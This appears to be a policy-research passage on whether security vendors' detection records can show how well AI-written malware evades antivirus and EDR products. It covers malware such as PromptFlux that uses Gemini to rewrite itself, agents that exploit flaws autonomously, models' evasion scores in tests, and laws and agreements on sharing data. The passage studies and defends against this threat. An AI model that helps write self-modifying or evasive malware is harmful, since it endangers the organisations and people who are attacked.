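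Field records also exist only after somebody has been attacked, and Palo Alto Networks published its study nearly 14 months after its records ended. A government that waited for such evidence could issue a warning only after attacks had happened and a vendor had published its analysis.

These are strong reasons not to make detection records a condition for publishing a warning, but weaker reasons for leaving out what companies already know or could find out. A security company can test a sample against its own product in an isolated laboratory, without any victims. Google identified both PromptFlux and PromptSteal in June 2025 and published its report in November, so it had about five months to test them. The results would have shown whether a standard product recognised the malware, though not how it performed in Ukraine.

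Early warnings are also more useful when readers can tell how early they are. Raz said that presenting PromptLock as "in the wild", meaning in real use, had led to widespread coverage. Some of the attention he welcomed therefore came from the inaccurate part of the story. That may work once, but a security team that drops other work for a university prototype will probably react more slowly to the next warning.

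The evidence a warning needs depends on the response it calls for. Adding a detection rule for PromptLock takes little work, so little is lost if no criminal ever uses anything like it. Replacing a company's security software or withdrawing a model from thousands of legitimate users is much more disruptive, so it is reasonable to check first whether existing software already stops the threat.

### Whether the assessments of 2025 held up

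Google expected this kind of activity to increase, and it did. In February 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was still describing productivity gains in target research, social engineering and malware development. By May, Google saw a shift from "nascent" AI-enabled operations to use on an "industrial scale". *Cybersecurity Alarms Grow Louder* reported that hackers had by then used a language model to find a previously unknown flaw in a popular web administration tool. In November, Google wrote that attackers were increasingly deploying autonomous systems of several AI agents. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reported that one such system exploited known flaws without human input.

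Gee had called the discoveries of November 2025 "pretty minor", which was a fair description of PromptFlux but would have been badly wrong as a forecast. Hutchins' remark that Gemini didn't know how to evade antivirus software is also out of date, because PromptFlux was built around Gemini 1.5 Flash. A criminal with a current model might do better, since GPT-6 Astra succeeded about half the time in Irregular's evasion exercises, though those exercises don't show how it would fare against a particular antivirus product.

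The growth has not come mainly from malware that rewrites itself, which got most of the attention in 2025. Recorded Future found that in the first half of 2026, AI mostly added to familiar kinds of attack. One example is PromptSpy, Android malware that uses Gemini to interpret what is on a phone's screen. Recorded Future did not find fully autonomous malware to be typical, but it noted that in a July incident involving Hugging Face, AI agents found, tested and exploited flaws with limited human help.

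Recorded Future's ranking of common malware is poor evidence that malware rarely uses a model to rewrite itself. Five of the top ten families were also there a year earlier, which suggests little change, but the company excluded some families whose files keep changing, to stop automatic variation from inflating the counts. Malware that rewrites itself with a model could be excluded for the same reason.

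Gee's advice to get the basics right has held up better than his assessment of AI malware. The system that Markovic described exploited flaws that already had patches, so a company that had installed them would have been safe from those exploits. Recorded Future counted 215 flaws that attackers exploited in the first half of 2026, and 53 of them dated from before 2025. But for 81 of the 215, exploitation began before the flaw appeared in the US national vulnerability database or within a week afterwards. Few companies patch everything that fast, so most also need software and staff that can detect an intruder who has got in.

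## Who holds detection records and who may use them

Google had about five months to test PromptFlux and PromptSteal against ordinary security software, and few companies were in a better position to do so. It develops the Gemini models, owns VirusTotal and employs Mandiant, a team that investigates break-ins. Google staff who want to compare a model's test scores with real attacks can ask colleagues for records, while staff at most other developers would have to ask another company.

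### Google's records of attempted use

Rodriguez and colleagues did use real-world records when they designed their framework for testing Gemini in 2025. They drew on three collections.

| Records | What they contain | How the researchers used them |
|---|---|---|
| More than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries | What attackers tried to do with a model | To choose kinds of attack that AI might assist |
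| Mandiant's threat intelligence | Reconstructions and timelines of real attacks | To find the stages that cost attackers most |
| A list of major incidents from CSIS, a US think tank | Attacks with serious consequences | To get a broad view of damaging attacks |

They selected seven kinds of attack from these, including phishing, malware and denial of service (flooding a service until it fails). They then looked for the stages that demand the most time, money or skill, reasoning that a model changes the threat most when it makes such a stage easy. They also asked experts to estimate what each stage had required in past cases. Finally, they obtained 50 unpublished puzzles that tested the relevant skills from Pattern Labs (now Irregular).

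The field records therefore influenced what the tests covered but not how Google scored them, which still depended on finding the flag.

The paper's summary describes the 12,000 records as "AI involvement in cyber incidents". Elsewhere the paper calls them "AI use attempts", which is more accurate, because they seem to consist mainly of requests that known hacking groups made to Gemini. Examples include requests for help analysing EDR software, writing malicious scripts and finding sensitive documents in a large store of files. Such records are good evidence of what hackers want from a model, but they don't show whether Gemini's answer was useful, whether the hackers acted on it, or how a victim's security software responded.

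Mandiant's records come closer to showing detection outcomes, because the timeline of a break-in can include when the victim noticed it. However, Rodriguez and colleagues used the records to estimate attackers' costs and report no detection rates. Investigators' cases are also a biased sample, because companies usually call investigators in after something has gone wrong. An attack that antivirus software stopped immediately is unlikely to become a case.

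The paper still draws a conclusion about detection from the puzzles. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 40% of those on operational security, which includes avoiding discovery, and about 6% of those on exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues took these results as a sign that the model would be moderately effective at helping attackers stay hidden. If each puzzle counts towards only one skill, the percentages correspond to 6 of 15 and 1 of 16. A standard 95% confidence interval for 6 of 15 is about 20% to 64%. The researchers suggest that the operational security puzzles were easier for Gemini because they depended less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands.

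The order was reversed in Irregular's 2026 exercises, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at exploitation but only about half the time at evasion. The two sets of tests differ too much to show that models have become relatively worse at evasion. But the reversal is a good reason to check such conclusions against real detections, and the 2025 paper reports no such check.

### CrowdStrike's argument about AI laboratories

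In August 2026, CrowdStrike's *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* argued that public tests of AI concentrate too much on finding and exploiting software flaws. Those tasks are easy to score because a flaw either exists or doesn't. But only 31% of breaches began with an attacker exploiting a flaw, according to Verizon data that CrowdStrike cites. The others began in ways such as phishing or the use of stolen passwords, and an attacker who logs in with a real password may be hard to tell from an employee.

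CrowdStrike says it observes trillions of events a day on its customers' systems and that frontier laboratories "lack the same access to operational threat intelligence". This is a fair description of OpenAI and Anthropic, but much less true of Google, and of Microsoft, which both develops AI models and receives telemetry from Defender.

CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in this argument. The article advertises the company's AI readiness service and its annual conference, and describes CrowdStrike as "positioned to define how AI should be measured". It also says existing benchmarks suffer from "agenda capture", meaning they reflect their creators' priorities. A benchmark that CrowdStrike built from its own telemetry would have the same problem, and would be harder for outsiders to check because they couldn't see the data.

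The evaluations that CrowdStrike wants also have a different purpose, which is to measure how well AI helps defenders against threats specific to each customer. That might suit a bank choosing a security product, but a developer deciding whether to release a model to the public needs results that apply across many organizations. CrowdStrike comes closest to measuring offensive uplift when it asks whether AI can imitate real attackers well enough to expose gaps in detection. It gives no results from such a test and doesn't offer developers access to its telemetry. CrowdStrike is right that public benchmarks lack important evidence, and it is one of the companies that could supply that evidence.

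### Why vendors keep the records

#### Customers' privacy

A detection record can identify a person or reveal that a company has had a break-in, so before records are released, someone has to sanitise them and accept the blame if a name gets through. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the security company WitFoo has released a public data set of 100 million events, with fields for computer names, user names and message text. WitFoo sanitised the data first and published the code it used, so outsiders can check the process.

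Privacy is a good reason to withhold raw records but a weaker reason to withhold totals. For example, Unit 42's finding that 12 of 405 files had reached customers doesn't identify any of those customers.

#### Contracts

Customers send telemetry to a security vendor so that the vendor can protect them. Their contracts might not let the vendor share it with an AI developer for a different purpose. The vendor could ask for permission, but if most banks and hospitals refused while small shops agreed, the records it could share would not represent its customers as a whole.

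Even companies that want to exchange information need detailed terms. The Frontier Model Forum's six members signed a sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists nine permitted uses of the shared information, such as improving safeguards or informing model evaluations. It also warns that organisations will share less if sharing creates a duty to report an incident to a regulator. A security vendor could face a similar problem, because a record of malware that its product missed may also be evidence of a breach that the customer hasn't reported.

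#### Competition

According to the same brief, sharing loses its value quickly when participants fear a competitive disadvantage. A security vendor that published its misses would give its rivals material for advertising. Since vendors largely grade themselves, it couldn't count on those rivals to publish theirs. Competition is probably a better explanation than privacy for why even totals are rarely published.

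Some of the companies that hold detection records compete with the AI developers that might want them. OpenAI, for example, would have to ask Microsoft for records from Defender and Google for records from Mandiant, and both companies also develop AI models. Either might hesitate to share evidence that would help a competitor release a model sooner, or that would reveal how often criminals had used its own model successfully.

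#### Informing attackers

A list of the attack tools that a security product misses would help criminals choose which to use. An overall detection rate would help them much less, especially because some criminals already test their malware against commercial products. MITRE has published detailed results for named products for years, and many vendors took part voluntarily. The risk to defenders therefore justifies withholding details of particular misses, at least until the vendor has fixed them, but not withholding every overall rate.

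The distinction is less clear when a total covers only a few files. If a vendor reported that it had missed two of the three known versions of a named program, its customers would learn something useful, but so would the program's author.

#### Incompatible records

Combining several vendors' records would be difficult even if all of them agreed to share. Products differ in how they group alerts and log repeated events, as MITRE's 2025 test and the experiment with Defender showed. WitFoo had to convert system logs, Windows audit records, cloud traffic logs and endpoint telemetry into a common format to make its own data set usable.

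Even a very large dataset is hard to interpret without an explanation of its records. DARPA, the US defence research agency, released more than 17 billion events from a corporate network, including normal activity and attacks, but provided little or no explanation of what the events meant. Researchers who don't know how a product records its alerts could easily mistake a difference in logging for a difference in detection.

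#### Malware from unreleased models

No field records exist for a model that nobody outside the developer has used. To get detection outcomes before release, someone has to run the model's attack tools against a security product. This carries a risk that Dumitras and Shou described in *Toward a Standard Benchmark for Computer Security Research*, before language models could write malware. A realistic security benchmark has to include dangerous code, which could damage other people's computers if it escaped.

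Sending such code to a vendor also raises legal questions. In testimony to the US Congress in June 2026, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, called for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). Export controls matter because a developer and a security vendor may have staff in several countries.

A developer could instead buy the security product and test it in its own laboratory, but the product's cloud protection might still send the malware to the vendor. Switching that protection off would make the test less realistic, as it did for Prinos and Brush.

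A confidentiality agreement with one vendor would probably address most of the concern about leaks. Developers already let outside assessors test unreleased models that can write malware, so giving a vendor some of that malware need not be riskier. The concern is a good reason to choose the vendor carefully, but it doesn't explain why so few developers publish any results from commercial EDR products.

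### Records that researchers have been able to use

#### Symantec's WINE

The most ambitious attempt to share a vendor's records with outside researchers was the Worldwide Intelligence Network Environment (WINE), a programme run by Symantec, a large antivirus company. *Benchmarking Computer Security Using WINE* describes two of its collections. One recorded known threats that Symantec's antivirus software had found on 90 million machines. The other recorded downloaded files for which Symantec had no signature yet, from 3.5 million machines whose users had opted in.

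The second collection is unusual because WINE kept records of unknown files too. Most detection records begin when a product recognises a file, so they don't show how long the file had gone unnoticed. With WINE, if Symantec later identified an unknown file as malicious, researchers could look back to see when it had first appeared. This let them measure misses that an ordinary list of alerts would have left out, though they still couldn't count malware that nobody ever recognised.

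In 2012, Dumitras and Efstathopoulos argued that only data from real computers under attack could show conclusively which security techniques make people safer. They wanted security to be measured from such data "rather than small lab experiments".

A study that year used the data to measure how long zero-day attacks last. According to *WINE*, a short description of the platform, security specialists had debated the impact of such attacks for more than a decade without knowing their duration. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras took malicious files that exploited flaws with known disclosure dates and searched download records from 11 million computers for copies that had appeared before those dates. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously connected with zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted 312 days on average, a figure that neither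 a laboratory test nor a survey of experts could have established.

The method depended on combining the vendor's private records with public information about software flaws. To study AI-written malware the same way, researchers would need a reliable list of files that a model had produced, and no such public list exists. WINE has ended, so researchers can't use it to study current malware.

#### EMBER2024

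EMBER2024, the collection that Joyce and colleagues built, is available to anyone. It provides hashes, labels and numerical descriptions of the files instead of live malware, which would be dangerous to distribute. Researchers can train and test a malware classifier on those descriptions.

EMBER2024 includes a separate "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that VirusTotal's engines missed at first. This makes it one of the few public sources of confirmed misses. A classifier's score on these files measures how well it detects malware that got past many antivirus engines.

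The set is much less useful for judging an AI model. It covers online scans, not attacks on customers' computers. It includes only files that several engines missed at first and later detected, so the number of files isn't a miss rate. The labels also don't identify files that a model helped to write.

#### The Cyber Threat Alliance

Security companies also exchange information privately. Palo Alto Networks gave its findings on the 405 AI-linked files to the members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, who share threat intelligence with each other. Michael Daniel, who leads the alliance, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he hadn't seen "too much change" in information sharing while the future of the US law protecting it was uncertain. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged other organisations from starting or expanding their own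 sharing.

This kind of exchange is more useful for improving detection than for measuring it. If one company shares the hash of a malicious file, the others can block the file. They can't learn from the hash how many customers encountered the file, or how long the first company's product took to recognise it. A member could volunteer those details, but its competitors don't need them to protect their own customers.

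### The US information-sharing law of 2015

Daniel was discussing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share information about identifying and defending against cyberthreats with each other and with the government. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the law protects them from antitrust and other liability for sharing, and exempts what they share from public disclosure rules. Companies must remove personal information first. Recent inspector general reviews have not found violations of that requirement, which suggests that privacy is a manageable problem, at least for this kind of information.

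Congress has kept the law alive through short extensions since its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025:

- On 12 November 2025, Congress extended it to 30 January 2026, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reported.
- On 3 February 2026, President Trump signed an extension to 30 September that also covered the earlier gap retroactively, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026).
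- A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December, as reported by DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

In the first week of December 2026, the law is therefore still in force but close to expiring. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years, while the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, has refused to support a long renewal without new limits on government pressure over online speech. Thirty-five business groups have told Congress that AI makes renewal more urgent because attackers can now exploit flaws so quickly.

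The law doesn't specifically mention AI. Daniel told Roll Call that its definitions could arguably cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but he wants Congress to update them. His example was distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. These attacks are a form of model theft, so the example doesn't address the detection of AI-written malware.

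A hash of a model-written file would fit easily with what companies already share. The government's automated exchange handles "indicators", which are technical signs that an attack is imminent, under way or may already have happened. A record that a product took three weeks to detect the file is harder to classify because it describes the defence as well as the attack, though it could still count as information about defending against a threat. However, a developer might want the record mainly to decide whether to release its next model, and it is unclear whether the law would protect sharing it for that purpose.

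The law makes sharing less risky but doesn't require it. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could require security vendors and cloud providers to share threat information. Congress took a similar step for critical infrastructure in 2022, with a law that requires certain organisations to report cyber incidents and ransom payments. Those reports would be a poor basis for a detection rate because they would leave out attacks not serious enough to report, including most of the malware that antivirus software blocks on arrival.

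### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on 2 June. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with other agencies and volunteers from industry. The clearinghouse's job is to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and does not include malware or the performance of security products.

The order also gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, but the order does not require them to get a licence.

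Classified tests could use defended networks or the government's own detection records. Secrecy would also reduce the risk of telling attackers what defenders miss. But the order requires neither kind of evidence, and the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". If the government rated a model as especially dangerous, the public might not be able to tell whether anyone had checked its tools against ordinary security software.

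### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is the only one of these arrangements designed specifically for frontier AI. It covers flaws in AI models, threats to them and "capabilities of concern", which include offensive cyberattacks. The Forum's *Progress Update* defines threats as attempts to manipulate frontier models or gain unauthorised access to them, so the category would not obviously include malware that a model wrote and antivirus software caught on somebody's laptop.

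A detection outcome could more plausibly count as evidence about a capability of concern. The agreement allows members to use shared information in model evaluations, so Microsoft could probably tell Anthropic how often Defender had caught files that Claude wrote. The published terms don't require Microsoft to do so, and its contracts with customers would still apply.

The update lists security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols as examples of what members have shared. These help developers protect their models and refuse dangerous requests, but not estimate what happens after a criminal gets a working tool.

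The Forum's membership is another limitation. Google and Microsoft have security businesses, but CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are not members, and the Forum plans to extend its sharing first to other frontier AI companies. According to its own brief, cybersecurity specialists could contribute knowledge that AI developers lack. Meserole told Congress that evaluations should reflect realistic threats and that policymakers should strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones. Strengthening existing channels would be quicker, but they mostly carry information for stopping attacks, and none is specifically set up to share whether defenders detected tools made by AI models. For now, developers and security vendors have to arrange such exchanges case by case, as Microsoft and Anthropic did when they investigated Midnight Blizzard.
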